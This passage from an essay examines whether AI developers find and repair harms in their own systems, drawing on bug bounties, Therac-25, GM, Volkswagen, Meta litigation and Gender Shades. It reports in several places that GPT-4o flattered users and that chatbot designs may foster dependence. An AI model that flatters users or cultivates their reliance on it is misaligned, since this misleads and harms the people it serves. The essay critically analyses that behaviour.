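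Insiders and outsiders also reported different kinds of fault. In Chromium, insiders most often found code that could read or write past the end of a block of memory, while outsiders most often found code that kept using memory after releasing it. Versions already in public use accounted for 79 per cent of outsiders' Chromium reports, compared with 50 per cent of insiders'. Atefi and colleagues conclude that outsiders complement a company's own experts. But even together, the two groups' reports did not perfectly match what attackers targeted. The part of Firefox that attackers exploited most often appeared relatively rarely in outsiders' reports, although the researchers could identify only 18 exploited vulnerabilities in that browser.

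Outsiders add less when they search the same way insiders do. Mozilla's *Bug Bounty Program Updates 2026* (March 2026) described a recent increase in duplicate reports, and cases of outside researchers racing the company's own tools to find the same fault. Mozilla responded by giving its automated methods seven days to find a problem first. It said it wanted to encourage original research instead of work that existing tools or its own staff could already do.

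An example from October 2026 concerns PHP, a programming language that runs about 70 per cent of websites. *PHP2Shell* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the project released emergency fixes for two flaws that could let an attacker run code on a server without logging in. The flaws had survived for years, according to *PHP2Shell* (Popular AI, 2026). The security firm Calif found one of them in August with help from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, during an audit that OpenAI paid for. Wiz, a security company owned by Google, independently found both flaws some weeks later.

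This is a clear success for outsiders, but outsiders had also audited PHP before. The security firm Quarkslab spent almost two months auditing it before a PHP release in November 2024, according to heise online's *PHP security check uncovers critical vulnerabilities*. Quarkslab found 27 vulnerabilities but still judged the code favourably. If the two flaws were already in the code that Quarkslab reviewed, its experts missed them too.

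Calif said that knowing PHP's history had mattered more than which AI model it used. A system's makers are supposed to have the advantage of knowing its history, but PHP is an open project, so anyone can read its code and much of its history, which isn't true of a closed AI model. The two finds are also weaker evidence of how many flaws remain than they might seem, because both Calif and Wiz used GPT-5.6 Sol, though Wiz also used one of Google's models and a tool of its own.

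### Estimating what everyone missed

Software engineers can use a method from ecology, called capture-recapture, to estimate how many faults two separate searches have missed. Ecologists use it to estimate how many fish live in a lake. They catch some fish, mark them, release them and fish again. The fewer marked fish they see in the second catch, the more fish there must be.

Suppose a developer's staff find 40 faults in a system and outsiders find 30, including 12 that the staff also found. The outsiders have found 12 of the 40 faults the staff found, or 30 per cent. If the searches were independent, the outsiders should also have found about 30 per cent of all the faults, so the estimated total is 100 (40 × 30 / 12). The two groups have found 58 different faults between them (40 + 30 − 12), which leaves an estimated 42 that nobody has found.

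Now suppose the system has another 50 faults that neither group can find, because both accept the assumption that produced them. The counts are still 40, 30 and 12, and the estimate is still 100, but the system has 150 faults and the searches have missed 92 of them.

A milder version of the problem occurs when some faults are easier to find than others. For example, half of 100 faults might be easy, with insiders finding 60 per cent of the easy ones and 20 per cent of the hard ones, and outsiders finding 50 and 10 per cent. The insiders again find 40 and the outsiders 30, but they now have 16 in common, so the estimate falls to 75. If the two groups instead specialise in different faults, they will have few in common, and the estimate will be too high.

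Atefi and colleagues found that about 9 per cent of the vulnerabilities in public versions of each browser had a second, independent discoverer. Such a low figure could mean that a great many vulnerabilities remain, but it also depends on how quickly the company repairs them, because nobody can rediscover a fault in the current version once the company has repaired it.

The outsiders in the original example found 30 faults but added only 18 to what the developer knew. A different group that found 20 would have been more useful if 19 of them were new. A developer that wants to find what it has missed should therefore look for people who will search differently, even if they are less skilled by its own standards. A school counsellor would probably find fewer problems in a chatbot than a machine-learning engineer, but more of them might be ones the developer's engineers had not considered.

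### Whether design flaws are as easy for outsiders to find

The browser and PHP figures mostly concern implementation faults, which suit bounties well. Everyone agrees that a browser should not use memory it has already freed, and an outsider can prove that it does by sending in a file that makes it crash. Mozilla now pays only for reports that include a simple test its staff can repeat. Someone who thinks a companion chatbot is making people lonelier can't send in a file that shows this happening, and also has to persuade the company that it is a problem.

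*Towards a Responsible AI Development Lifecycle* (Galinkin, 2022) adapts several methods from computer security to AI, and they suit different people. In a design review, which Galinkin wants done before release, reviewers ask where the data comes from, which features the model uses, and what happens automatically as a result of its predictions. Insiders can do this most easily, since it depends on plans and records that outsiders rarely see. In a penetration test, people with an attacker's skills try to make the finished system do harm. Outsiders can do this well, and Galinkin extends it to harms such as bias.

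Outsiders have already found some design-level harms in this way. In 2021 Twitter offered bounties for evidence of bias in the algorithm that cropped pictures on its site, and the contest revealed a preference for young, pretty, white faces. Entrants could show this by changing a picture and seeing what the algorithm did, without following anyone for months. GPT-4o's flattery was also easy to show, often with a single screenshot.

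Galinkin's scheme depends on organisations wanting to find the harm they do and having people who know how to look for it. Galinkin admits that most lack those people, citing a survey in which only 3 of 28 organisations had tested the security of their machine-learning systems. That figure dates from 2021 and is weak evidence about today's largest AI developers, but it is better evidence about the many smaller companies that build on their models.

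When looking for design flaws, insiders have the advantage of knowing what the designers assumed, while outsiders are more willing to doubt those assumptions. But an outsider who has never seen the plans may not know that an assumption was made.

### The Therac-25

The Therac-25, a computer-controlled machine that Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL) made for treating cancer with radiation, gave six patients massive overdoses between June 1985 and January 1987. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) describes how hard AECL found it to believe this.

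In December 1985, a woman at a hospital in Yakima, Washington, developed a striped reddening of the skin after treatment with the Therac-25. AECL wrote to the hospital that no malfunction of the machine could have caused it, and gave two pages of technical reasons. The hospital's staff accepted this. AECL had recently modified the machine and told the staff that its analysis showed an improvement in safety of "at least five orders of magnitude", or a factor of 100,000.

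The following March, an operator in Tyler, Texas, was preparing to treat a man with an electron beam. She typed "x" for X-ray by mistake, quickly changed it to "e", and turned on the beam. The machine stopped, displayed "Malfunction 54", and indicated that the patient had received too little radiation. It often paused for no serious reason, so she pressed the key to continue. The prescribed dose was 180 rads, but later simulations suggested he had received between 16,500 and 25,000. He died five months after the treatment.

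Two AECL engineers spent a day testing the machine and could not reproduce the malfunction. One reportedly said that the Therac-25 could not overdose a patient. They suggested that the man might have had an electric shock, so an independent engineering firm examined the machine and found no electrical fault. The hospital resumed using it on 7 April. Four days later, the same operator made the same quick correction while treating another man, who died within three weeks.

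The hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, took the machine out of service and began his own investigation. The operator remembered exactly what she had typed, and the two of them repeated it until "Malfunction 54" appeared. They found that the error depended on how quickly the prescription was edited. An operator who had entered thousands of prescriptions could edit fast enough to cause an overdose, but Hager needed practice to do it reliably. When an AECL engineer called the next day to say that he still could not reproduce the error, Hager explained that the engineer had to type faster. AECL then reproduced the error on one of its own machines.

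AECL did better once it knew what to look for. It measured the dose at 25,000 rads, while Hager's instruments could establish only that it was above 4,000. Hager could show that the machine was dangerous, but he could not have identified the cause from what the screen displayed. AECL explained to US regulators that one part of the software could miss a quick correction while another part acted on it, leaving the machine with mismatched settings.

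The missed correction was an implementation fault, and AECL's earlier machine, the Therac-20, had it too. Frank Borger, a physicist at the University of Chicago, noticed that his Therac-20 kept blowing fuses whenever new students started using it, and worked out that their unusual ways of editing prescriptions were triggering the same error. Nobody was hurt, because the Therac-20 had separate electrical circuits that stopped the beam. AECL chose to design the Therac-25 to rely largely on software for this protection. Leveson and Turner consider that unsafe design more important than the coding error, and warn that removing bugs one by one is not the way to make a system safe.

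Outsiders had mixed success. The staff at Yakima had good technical support but could not investigate, partly because AECL told them it knew of no similar injuries. The engineering firm in Tyler was independent of AECL, but it was testing AECL's theory about an electric shock, so it lacked technical independence on the most important point. Hager succeeded because he had the machine, the skill to test it, and a colleague who used it every day.

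This case is limited evidence about AECL's engineers. Leveson notes in *Medical Devices* that nobody officially investigated the accidents, so information about how the company developed and checked the software is incomplete. The engineers may have been blind to their own mistakes, as Myers would predict, or they may have typed too slowly to trigger the fault. In either case, their confidence made things worse because it gave hospitals a reason to stop looking for the cause.

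### How much independence safety standards require

Standards for safety-critical systems require more independent checking as the possible harm increases. IEC 61508 is a general standard for electronic safety systems, ISO 26262 covers road vehicles, and DO-178C covers software in aircraft. Each sorts systems or software into levels, with different requirements for each.

| Standard | Where the danger is lower | Where the danger is highest |
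|---|---|---|
| IEC 61508 | An independent person can assess safety | An independent organisation must assess safety |
| ISO 26262 | Some checks need only a different person | The safety assessor must be independent of the responsible department in management, resources and authority to release the product |
| DO-178C | 2 of 26 objectives require independence | 30 of 71 objectives require independence |

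At its middle levels, IEC 61508 favours more independence when the makers have little experience of similar designs, or when the design is unusually complex or new. All of these conditions apply to the most advanced AI models. But a separate part of the same company can count as an independent organisation under the standard if it has its own management and resources.

These standards thus follow Myers's rule for individuals, but not his stronger view that organisations should not test their own programs. The manufacturer still does most of the testing. Under DO-178C, verification can count as independent if a colleague of the programmer, or in some cases a software tool, checks the work.

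None of this ensures technical independence. A reviewer with a separate manager and budget may have had the same training as the designers and make the same mistake, as the students in Virginia and California did. Under DO-178C, reviewers also check software mainly against its requirements, so they can do their job properly and still approve a harmful design if the requirements are wrong. Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed after flight-control software did what its designers had specified.

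## Whether developers have reason to look, report and repair

People at a company can know that its design harms users and still not fix it. Repairs cost money, and if the harmful feature is popular, removing it drives customers away. Under premise 4, developers still have reason to look for harm, report it and repair it. Simple arithmetic shows when they are likely to have such reason.

### When a repair pays

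Assume for now that a company cares only about money and already knows about the harm. If it leaves the design alone, it may have to pay for the harm later. Let p be the probability that it has to pay and L the amount it would lose. If it repairs the design, it spends C on the work and gives up R in revenue. It repairs when

p × L > C + R

Suppose the design does $100 million of harm, and the company would be liable for all of it. Repairing the design would cost the company $25 million, including $20 million in lost revenue. If the chance of having to pay for the harm is 10 per cent, doing nothing has an expected cost of $10 million, so the company does nothing. It would repair the design only if that chance were above 25 per cent. Society would gain from the repair in either case, because $25 million would prevent $100 million of harm.

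Most of that threshold comes from lost revenue. If the repair lost no revenue, a 5 per cent chance of having to pay would be enough to justify it. Many implementation faults are like this, since a fault such as a crash rarely earns revenue. But if the harmful feature earned $60 million, the threshold would be 65 per cent.

Delay weakens the threat of liability. If the company expects to pay in ten years, and discounts future money at 8 per cent a year, $100 million is worth about $46 million to it today, and the threshold rises from 25 to 54 per cent. The threat is also weaker for a company that can't pay in full. If losing $40 million would bankrupt it, it has no more than that to lose, and the threshold is 62.5 per cent. The economist Steven Shavell named this the "judgment proof problem" in 1986.

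### When it pays not to know

A company that does not know whether its design does harm has to decide whether to look. Suppose its managers think there is an even chance that the design does $100 million of harm, and a $1 million study would show whether it does. Without the study, injured users have little evidence, and the company has a 10 per cent chance of having to pay for any harm. If the study finds harm, the users' lawyers can demand the results, and that chance rises to 30 per cent.

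Not looking has an expected cost of $5 million (half of 10 per cent of $100 million). Looking costs $1 million for the study, plus an even chance of a $25 million repair, for an expected cost of $13.5 million. The company therefore saves $8.5 million on average by not looking, even though it would repair the harm if it knew about it.

The law can change this by making companies liable for harm they should have discovered. If the chance of having to pay were 60 per cent whether or not the company had looked, not looking would cost $30 million and looking would still cost $13.5 million. The strict liability Justice Traynor wanted has a similar effect, because it doesn't depend on whether the company was careless. It doesn't entirely remove the incentive not to look, because an injured person still has to prove that the product caused the injury, and the company's own study may be the best evidence.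 US courts can also award punitive damages, an extra sum meant to punish, against a company that knew of a danger and ignored it.

### General Motors

The ignition switch in the Chevrolet Cobalt and several other small General Motors (GM) cars could slip out of position while the car was moving. This cut the engine and could stop the airbags from inflating in a crash. The switch was weaker than GM's specification required, so this was partly an implementation fault, but GM had approved the switch and kept using it.

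In 2014 GM hired Anton Valukas, a former federal prosecutor, to find out why it had taken so long to recall the cars. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Valukas report on GM's fatal ignition switch flaws*, his team interviewed more than 230 people and reviewed more than 41 million documents. They concluded that incompetence and neglect had let the problem continue for 11 years in about 2.6 million cars. Insurance Journal (2014) reports that a product safety team had tried to reproduce the problems drivers complained about by driving around a company car park. At the time of the investigation, the switch had been linked to at least 13 deaths. GM's compensation fund later accepted claims for 124 deaths.

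GM's engineers had considered changing the switch in 2005, but closed the inquiry because no solution offered "an acceptable business case". They were treating a stalling car as an inconvenience to customers and did not count the deaths, so their decision only resembled the calculation above. The company's lawyers later failed to act on warnings that it could face punitive damages. The threat of liability was real, but it did not lead to a recall.

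One reason is that the arithmetic treats a company as a single person who adds up the costs and decides. According to NAFUSA's *Valukas Issues GM Internal Investigation Report* (2014), Valukas wrote that the switch had passed through "an astonishing number of committees" and that he could not identify any decision-maker. He found no evidence of a deliberate cover-up. GM dismissed 15 employees. ACC Docket, a magazine for in-house lawyers, concluded that junior lawyers who are not nearly certain of a danger tend to report it through the normal chain of command instead of taking it to the top.

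Valukas's law firm also worked for GM, and the Center for Auto Safety, a consumer group, disputed his account. Its *CAS Letter to GM Investigator Anton Valukas* (2014) complained that he had produced something close to a corporate defence against criminal charges, and had left out evidence that GM's most senior managers regarded stalling as a safety defect. Its *CAS Statement on GM Release of Valukas Report* added that he had ignored 2,004 death and injury claims that GM itself had reported to the regulator. On Valukas's account, nobody at GM put the facts together, but if his critics were right, senior people knew enough to act and didn't.

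The Center for Auto Safety also says that GM chose the dangerous switch over a safer one in 2001, then adopted the safer one in 2006 as a "silent remedy". This protected people who bought new cars but left the dangerous switch in older ones. In 2013 an engineer working for the parents of a woman who had died in a Cobalt helped to reveal the change by comparing her switch with a newer one. The two were different, though GM had not changed the part number. AI developers can also repair a system without reporting the harm. If the model runs on their own servers, the repair reaches everyone at once, but people misled by the earlier version may never find out.

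### Volkswagen

At Volkswagen, the harmful design was a deliberate crime. In about 2006, engineers developing a new diesel engine realised that it could not both satisfy customers and meet stricter US emissions limits. They used software that recognised an official emissions test and reduced pollution during it. The cars polluted far more on the road.

VW had little reason to fear the official tests, because its engineers knew what the tests would look like. In 2013, researchers at West Virginia University, working for a non-profit group called the International Council on Clean Transportation, fitted measuring equipment to diesel cars and drove them on ordinary roads. They had not set out to catch VW, but their results, published the next year, showed that one VW model emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides. They couldn't see the software, but could show that the cars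 behaved differently outside the laboratory. When regulators asked VW to explain, it blamed technical problems and unusual driving conditions. It admitted the truth in September 2015, after the regulators threatened not to approve the next year's diesels for sale.

The Justice Department's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion* puts the number of cars at about 590,000, so these US penalties alone came to about $7,300 a car. VW also pleaded guilty to obstructing justice by destroying documents, according to the department. Penalties of that size would probably have deterred VW if it had expected to pay them. The case shows that a company's knowledge of its product can make it better at deceiving people, but it offers little evidence about honest developers who misjudge their own work.

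### Who pays for drug trials

*Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017) reviewed 75 papers that compared drug and medical device studies sponsored by the manufacturer with studies the manufacturer didn't pay for. The sponsored studies were 27 per cent more likely to report that the product worked, and 34 per cent more likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion. For example, if 60 of every 100 independent studies reported that the product worked, about 76 of every 100 sponsored studies would.

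The conclusions of sponsored studies were also less likely to agree with their results, though only six papers compared this. The evidence on side effects was too uncertain to show a difference in either direction. This limits what we can learn from the review about harm, which matters more here than whether a product works.

A later journal version, also called *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2018), reports that the sponsored studies did as well as others on most standard checks for bias. They did better on blinding, which means keeping patients or researchers from knowing who received which treatment. Lundh and colleagues concluded that the standard checks could not explain the difference in results.

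A more innocent explanation for part of it is that a company may pay for a large trial only when it already has good reason to think the drug works. But a company can also get a favourable result without falsifying data, by choosing a weak rival treatment for comparison or measuring what its drug does best. An AI developer has similar choices. It could test a companion chatbot by asking users whether they enjoyed the conversation, and publish accurate results without finding out whether those users had stopped seeing their friends.

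### What court records show about Meta's research

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, has employed many researchers to study its users. Much of what outsiders know about their work comes from documents Meta had to hand over in lawsuits. Some of the best-known claims about these documents are still allegations.

In one filing, US school districts allege that Meta called off further work on a study, and did not publish the findings, after it found that Facebook harmed people. In the study, a 2020 project called Mercury, Meta's scientists worked with the survey firm Nielsen to measure the effects of giving up Facebook (Carrier Management, 2025). According to internal documents quoted in the filing, people who stopped for a week reported less depression, anxiety, loneliness and social comparison. The districts also say that at least one researcher argued internally that the study pointed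 to a causal link, and that Meta did not share the results with Congress (TechSpot).

Meta says it stopped the study because the method was flawed, according to The National's *Meta buried 'causal' evidence of social media harm, US court filings allege* (2025). That could be true, since people who give up Facebook know they have done so, and those who have read that it is bad for them may expect to feel better and report that they do. But if a flawed study suggests that a product makes people depressed, a company that wants to know whether it does can run a better one.

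The D.C. Superior Court's *Order Granting the District's Opposed Motion for an Order Finding No Privilege*, issued by Judge Yvonne Williams in October 2025, covers a separate set of four internal Meta documents from late 2022 and 2023. In two of them, Meta researchers passed on lawyers' advice to remove parts of their research that showed Meta knew teenagers were developmentally vulnerable, because government investigators could use it. The third concerned lawyers' efforts to block or redesign research on harm to teenagers' mental health, and the fourth legal advice about a presentation to executives on teenagers' exposure to harmful content.

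Communications between lawyers and clients are normally confidential, but not if the client is using the advice to commit a crime, a fraud or similar misconduct. Williams ruled that this exception applied and ordered Meta to hand over the documents. She found only "probable cause", meaning reasonable grounds to believe that Meta had acted on such advice, and wrote that she was not being asked to decide whether it had. Engadget's *Meta lawyers tried to block internal research showing teen harm, judge rules* reports that Meta disagreed with the ruling and said that "no research findings were deleted or destroyed".

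Two California courts considered the same documents in January 2026 and came to the opposite conclusion. *Brief Amici Curiae of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States* (2026), filed in support of Meta by two business associations, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce and NetChoice, describes both rulings. The federal court, which had sworn statements from the employees, said it had not been shown that Meta destroyed the underlying research, and noted that versions from before and after the advice still existed. In July, Washington's appeals court let Williams's order stand. According to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Case Updates* (2026), it held only that she had made no "clear and indisputable error", which is weaker than holding that she was right.

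The other California court, in Los Angeles, held that lawyers' advice about the direction of future research, and about whether to publish the findings, is confidential as long as nobody destroys the evidence or conceals it in litigation. The business associations call advice on reducing legal risk routine. If they are right, companies can lawfully let their fear of lawsuits affect which harms their researchers study, and outsiders will seldom find out. That fear gives companies the same motive not to know as in the $1 million study.

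Meta did at least pay for research on teenagers' mental health. A company that had never done such research would have had no embarrassing documents to hand over, and its lawyers might well have preferred that.

### Where the lawsuits over design stand

US law largely protects internet companies from liability for what their users post. ABC News' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026) explains that plaintiffs have therefore concentrated on design features such as autoplay and infinite scroll, which keeps adding posts so that a feed never ends. Claims Journal's *Meta Settles With Teen During Trial Testing Claims Social Media Caused Depression* (2026) reports that thousands of these suits are pending. The main results in 2026 were as follows:

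| Case | Outcome | What the court or jury found |
|---|---|---|
| A young woman against Meta and YouTube, Los Angeles | Jury awarded $6 million in March; Meta appealed, and YouTube said it would | Both companies were negligent, and this was a substantial factor in harming her |
| New Mexico against Meta, over harm to children | Jury imposed $375 million in March; judge ordered a further $567 million in August; Meta said it would appeal | 75,000 violations of consumer law, and a public nuisance |
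| 52 attorneys general against Meta | Settled in August for up to $17.1 billion | Nothing; Meta admitted no wrongdoing |
| Two teenagers against Meta, Snap, TikTok and YouTube, Los Angeles | All four companies had settled by 2 November | Nothing |

The New Mexico ruling has the broadest findings about design. It followed a seven-week jury trial and a three-week hearing before a judge, according to the New Mexico Courts' *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026). ABC News' *Meta ordered to pay $567M by New Mexico court* (2026) reports that the judge found Meta intentionally used endless scrolling, autoplay, notifications and recommendations to keep people, especially teenagers, on its platforms longer. He also found that these features contributed to higher rates of depression, self-harm and eating disorders. In a passage quoted by Tech Policy Press, he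 called Meta's platforms "a significant contributing cause" of a teenage mental health crisis. Meta disputes this and has said that teenagers' mental health is too complex to link to a single app.

The settlements are weaker evidence of harm, because a company may settle a claim it considers false to avoid the risk and expense of a trial. Law360's *Snap Inks 11th Hour Deals Ending Social Media Harm Trial* reports that Snap was the last company to settle in the second Los Angeles case, and did so during jury selection.

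Lawsuits over chatbot design have followed a similar strategy. In 2024 Megan Garcia sued the companion-chatbot company Character.AI and Google after her 14-year-old son killed himself. She alleged that the chatbot's design had made him harmfully dependent on it. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of her claims proceed, and treated the app as a product where the claims concerned its design rather than the ideas it expressed. Judges assume at that stage that the plaintiff's account is true, so the judge did not decide whether the chatbot had caused the boy's death. The companies agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families in January 2026.

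The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who killed himself in April 2025, sued OpenAI that August. They allege that the company designed GPT-4o to encourage psychological dependence and rushed its safety testing. OpenAI denied responsibility, arguing that Raine had misused ChatGPT and that the chatbot had told him more than 100 times to seek help. The allegations alone don't establish whether the design was at fault.

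### How much liability and reputation change

Liability has already led Meta to accept design changes. *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026) lists limits on teenagers' access and notifications at night, the option of a feed that isn't personalised, and like counts hidden by default. James Steyer, who runs the advocacy group Common Sense Media, said the deal proved that "the prospect of paying real money works". Others pointed out that the settlement leaves infinite scroll in place and relies heavily on parents.

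The threat took a long time to have this effect. One of the plaintiffs in the second Los Angeles case was 18 when she settled, and says she began using the platforms at about nine. The sums are also small relative to Meta's revenue of more than $200 billion a year. Even if Meta paid all of the $6 million verdict, that would be less than 16 minutes of revenue, and the $12 billion that the multistate settlement guarantees is about three weeks' revenue. A single verdict is therefore a weak deterrent, but if 3,000 plaintiffs each won $6 million, the companies would owe $18 billion.

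The effect on a company's reputation is harder to measure. In October 2026 another New Mexico judge ordered Meta to pay $25 billion for deceiving Facebook users about privacy, in a case that did not concern addictive design. The state had asked for more, arguing that Meta would change only if its share price suffered. Schuettler (2026), in *Meta ordered to pay New Mexico $25 billion for deceiving users*, reports that the shares rose 2 per cent after the announcement. Investors may have expected Meta to win its appeal or been thinking about the quarterly results due later that day. Still, it's hard to argue from this case that the market reliably punishes misconduct.

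Reputation probably matters more to a company whose customers can easily leave. People who dislike Instagram may stay because their friends are there, but someone who distrusts one chatbot can open another in a minute. After GPT-4o's flattery was widely mocked, OpenAI withdrew the update within days. But users can punish a company only for harm they notice, and they are much more likely to notice flattery than a gradual loss of friends.

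### Staff, customers and published findings

People who work for AI companies care about more than money. Many could earn a good living elsewhere, and some joined because they were worried about what AI might do. At Meta, researchers recorded the evidence that courts later read, and Arturo Béjar, who once led work on child safety there, testified against the company in the trial that ended with the August settlement. At OpenAI, testers warned that the GPT-4o update felt off. Staff at neither company had the power to make managers act, so their objections mainly left a record. Such objections can do more if the company lets worried employees delay a launch, or if the law protects employees who go to a regulator.

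Customers who pay for reliability give developers a much stronger reason to repair. If an accounting firm uses a model to check invoices and the model keeps inventing figures, the firm will notice and buy a different one. A repair that costs $5 million and brings in $10 million of new business pays for itself even if nobody sues. This incentive should work well for many confident falsehoods, because the customer suffers from the error and can detect it.

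Commercial pressure to fix harms works less well when the buyer isn't the person harmed, as with the algorithm that ranked patients for extra care. It also fails when users like what harms them, as Anthropic's study of Claude conversations and their thumbs-up ratings suggests.

AI developers have nevertheless published findings that make their products look bad. Anthropic published that study, and OpenAI published its estimates of how many ChatGPT users show signs of psychosis or suicidal planning. In April 2025 OpenAI reported that its new o3 model hallucinated, or made things up, on 33 per cent of a set of questions about people, roughly double the rate of its older o1 model. In March it had published a four-week experiment with the MIT Media Lab involving nearly 1,000 people. Those who used ChatGPT more each day tended to be lonelier and more dependent on it. This may be because lonely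 people use it more, but a company that only wanted good publicity would have had little reason to release the result.

These disclosures are evidence for premise 4, and a cynical view of developers doesn't explain them well. Some employees want other researchers to know about the problems, and a reputation for candour may help a company attract staff and cautious customers. But we can't tell how many unfavourable findings the same companies kept to themselves. The evidence would also be stronger if a developer published findings that its most profitable feature was harmful, and then removed it. OpenAI released its figures on distress when it announced a model that handled these conversations better, so it could present the bad news along with a repair.

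Publishing research can become riskier as lawsuits multiply. If plaintiffs use every candid study against the company that released it, while companies that did no research escape liability, developers will learn to do less research.

### Engagement and competition

A business that earns more when people spend more time with its product loses revenue when it helps them stop. This link is most direct with advertising, because each extra hour gives the company more chances to show ads. OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in early 2026. Subscriptions weaken the link, since subscribers pay the same fee however long they chat, and longer chats cost the company more in computing. But the company still loses revenue when subscribers stop needing a companion chatbot, because they will eventually cancel.

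Competition further discourages repairs, because customers may move to a rival that hasn't made them. Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe this pressure at OpenAI after GPT-5 replaced the more flattering GPT-4o as the default. In October 2025 Nick Turley, who runs ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" and told staff that the safer chatbot wasn't connecting with users. An accompanying memo set a goal to increase daily users by 5 per cent by the end of the year. OpenAI had made a repair that helped people, and within months its managers were worrying about its effect on usage. This doesn't show that they reversed the repair, but it shows why a repair may not last.

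Competition to release new models also leaves developers less time to look for harms. An extra month of testing may reveal a harm that takes weeks to appear, but rivals can use that month to win customers.

Meta's August settlement contains an unusual response to this problem, in that Meta accepted some terms only on condition that its rivals could not take advantage. About $5 billion of the total depends on TikTok, YouTube and Snap accepting similar restrictions for teenagers and comparable payments. If they do, Meta will pay the states more, block access for longer at night and tighten its daily time limit.

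In the example of the $25 million repair, suppose that $16 million of the $20 million in lost revenue would come from customers moving to rivals. If every company had to make the same repair, the company would keep that $16 million, and the total cost would fall to $9 million. The company that did nothing when its chance of having to pay was 10 per cent would now make the repair.

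## Who can repair a harmful design

Suppose a tutoring company builds its service on a developer's language model, and the tutor praises every essay, even the bad ones. According to premise 5, only developers can change the design. The company could still make its tutor stricter in an afternoon by rewriting the instructions it gives the model, but it couldn't change the training that taught the model to flatter.

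### From new instructions to a new objective

The quickest repair is to change the system prompt, for example by telling the model to name an essay's weakest point before praising anything. A deployer, anyone running an open-weight model, or a developer working on its own products can do this in minutes. OpenAI did it before withdrawing the flattering version of GPT-4o. But a new prompt doesn't change the model itself, which may still flatter in situations the instructions don't cover, or late in a long conversation, when the instruction is one sentence among thousands.

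A filter is a separate program that checks the user's message or the model's reply before it is sent, and blocks anything it classifies as harmful. A developer or deployer can add one within days. Someone running an open-weight model can also add or remove one. Filters work well for harms that show up in a single message, such as instructions for making a bomb. They are poor at catching flattery, because a compliment harms a pupil only if the pupil never hears anything else.

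Further fine-tuning changes the model's internal numbers. Someone might collect 5,000 essays with honest comments and train the model to write similar comments. The training may take only hours, but collecting good examples can take weeks. Developers can do this, and so can anyone with a copy of an open-weight model. The deployer of a closed model can do it only if the developer offers fine-tuning as a service. Afterwards, the model may comment honestly on essays but still flatter people about their business plans.

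If the model flatters because training rewarded users' approval, a more thorough repair is to change the reward signals and repeat that stage of training. The developer might give approval less weight, or reward comments that match those of experienced teachers. Retraining usually takes weeks. People with an open-weight model can train it on their own rewards if they have the skill and computing power, but they can't redo the original training unless the developer has published its data and methods. The new signals will also have gaps, since a model can match teachers' comments and still discourage pupils.

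Retraining from scratch can also remove tendencies that the model picked up in pre-training, for instance by leaving out some of the data. It takes months and costs so much that, in practice, only the developer or a rival of similar size can do it. If the developer keeps the objective that caused the harm, the new model will probably learn to flatter too.

The most fundamental repair is to change the product's purpose. If the tutoring company judges its service by the minutes pupils spend on it, it has reason to prefer a flattering tutor, whichever model it uses. It could judge the service by pupils' progress instead. Managers can decide this in one meeting, but rebuilding the service to match may take months, and pupils who were misled about their writing will still be behind. The developer can't make this decision for the company, but it can refuse to supply the model.

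Premise 5 is therefore false as worded. Developers are almost the only ones who can change a closed model's pre-training or reward signals, but others can also change its instructions, its filters or a deployer's objectives. Developers have even less control over an open-weight model, because they can publish a repaired version but can't alter the copies people have already downloaded.

Software suppliers have a similar difficulty. Willis (2025), of Google's Project Zero, which looks for security flaws in many companies' products, describes an "upstream patch gap". This is the time between a supplier's fix and its arrival in the products of companies that use the supplier's code. If a chip maker repairs a flaw, phone owners remain at risk until the phone maker passes the repair on. Likewise, a tutoring company that keeps using an older version of a model, perhaps because its staff have tested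 it thoroughly, still has that version's faults.

### How a repair can cause new faults

Training adjusts many of a model's internal numbers at once, so a change meant to affect one behaviour often affects others. Suppose an AI tutor always agrees with its pupils, who answer its questions correctly 80 per cent of the time. Its verdicts are then also correct 80 per cent of the time. If the developer trains it to disagree more and it ends up disagreeing at random half the time, its verdicts will be correct only 50 per cent of the time.

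A test of only wrong answers would show a large improvement, because the tutor now rejects half of them and used to reject none. But it also rejects half of the right answers, so only 50 per cent of its verdicts are now correct. To notice this, the developer also has to test right answers, where the old behaviour was harmless.

Two organisations can also repair the same fault without knowing it. The tutoring company may have told the model to be harsh because it flattered pupils too much. If the developer then trains the flattery out of the model and the instruction remains, pupils may get a cruel tutor, even though each change was reasonable on its own. The developer can reduce this risk by telling deployers what it has changed, and deployers can retest their products with each new version.

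Instructions and filters are easier to undo than training, so they are a sensible choice for the first few days, while the developer looks for the cause. But if a new system prompt stops the complaints, the developer may never find and fix that cause.

### Gender Shades and its follow-up

A company that can repair its design may not do so until outsiders put pressure on it. The best-known evidence comes from an older and much simpler kind of AI, programs that label a photographed face as male or female. For *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru tested three such programs, sold by Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++. They used photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries, chosen to roughly balance women and men, and lighter and darker skin.

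Overall, the programs were right 88 to 94 per cent of the time, but each made most of its mistakes on darker-skinned women, who were 21 per cent of the people in the photographs. The pattern was much the same among South African members alone, whose photographs were consistently good, so poor pictures from some countries could not fully explain it.

The researchers sent their findings to the companies in December 2017 and published them, with the companies' names, the following February. All three companies released new versions, IBM after 66 days and the other two after about six months. In August 2018, Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test and added Amazon and Kairos (*Actionable Auditing*, 2019). The table gives error rates in per cent.

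| Company | Lighter men, 2017 | Lighter women, 2017 | Darker men, 2017 | Darker women, 2017 | Darker women, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 0.0 | 1.7 | 6.0 | 20.8 | 1.5 |
| Face++ | 0.8 | 6.0 | 0.7 | 34.5 | 4.1 |
| IBM | 0.3 | 7.1 | 12.0 | 34.7 | 17.0 |
| Kairos | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested | 22.5 |
| Amazon | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested | 31.4 |

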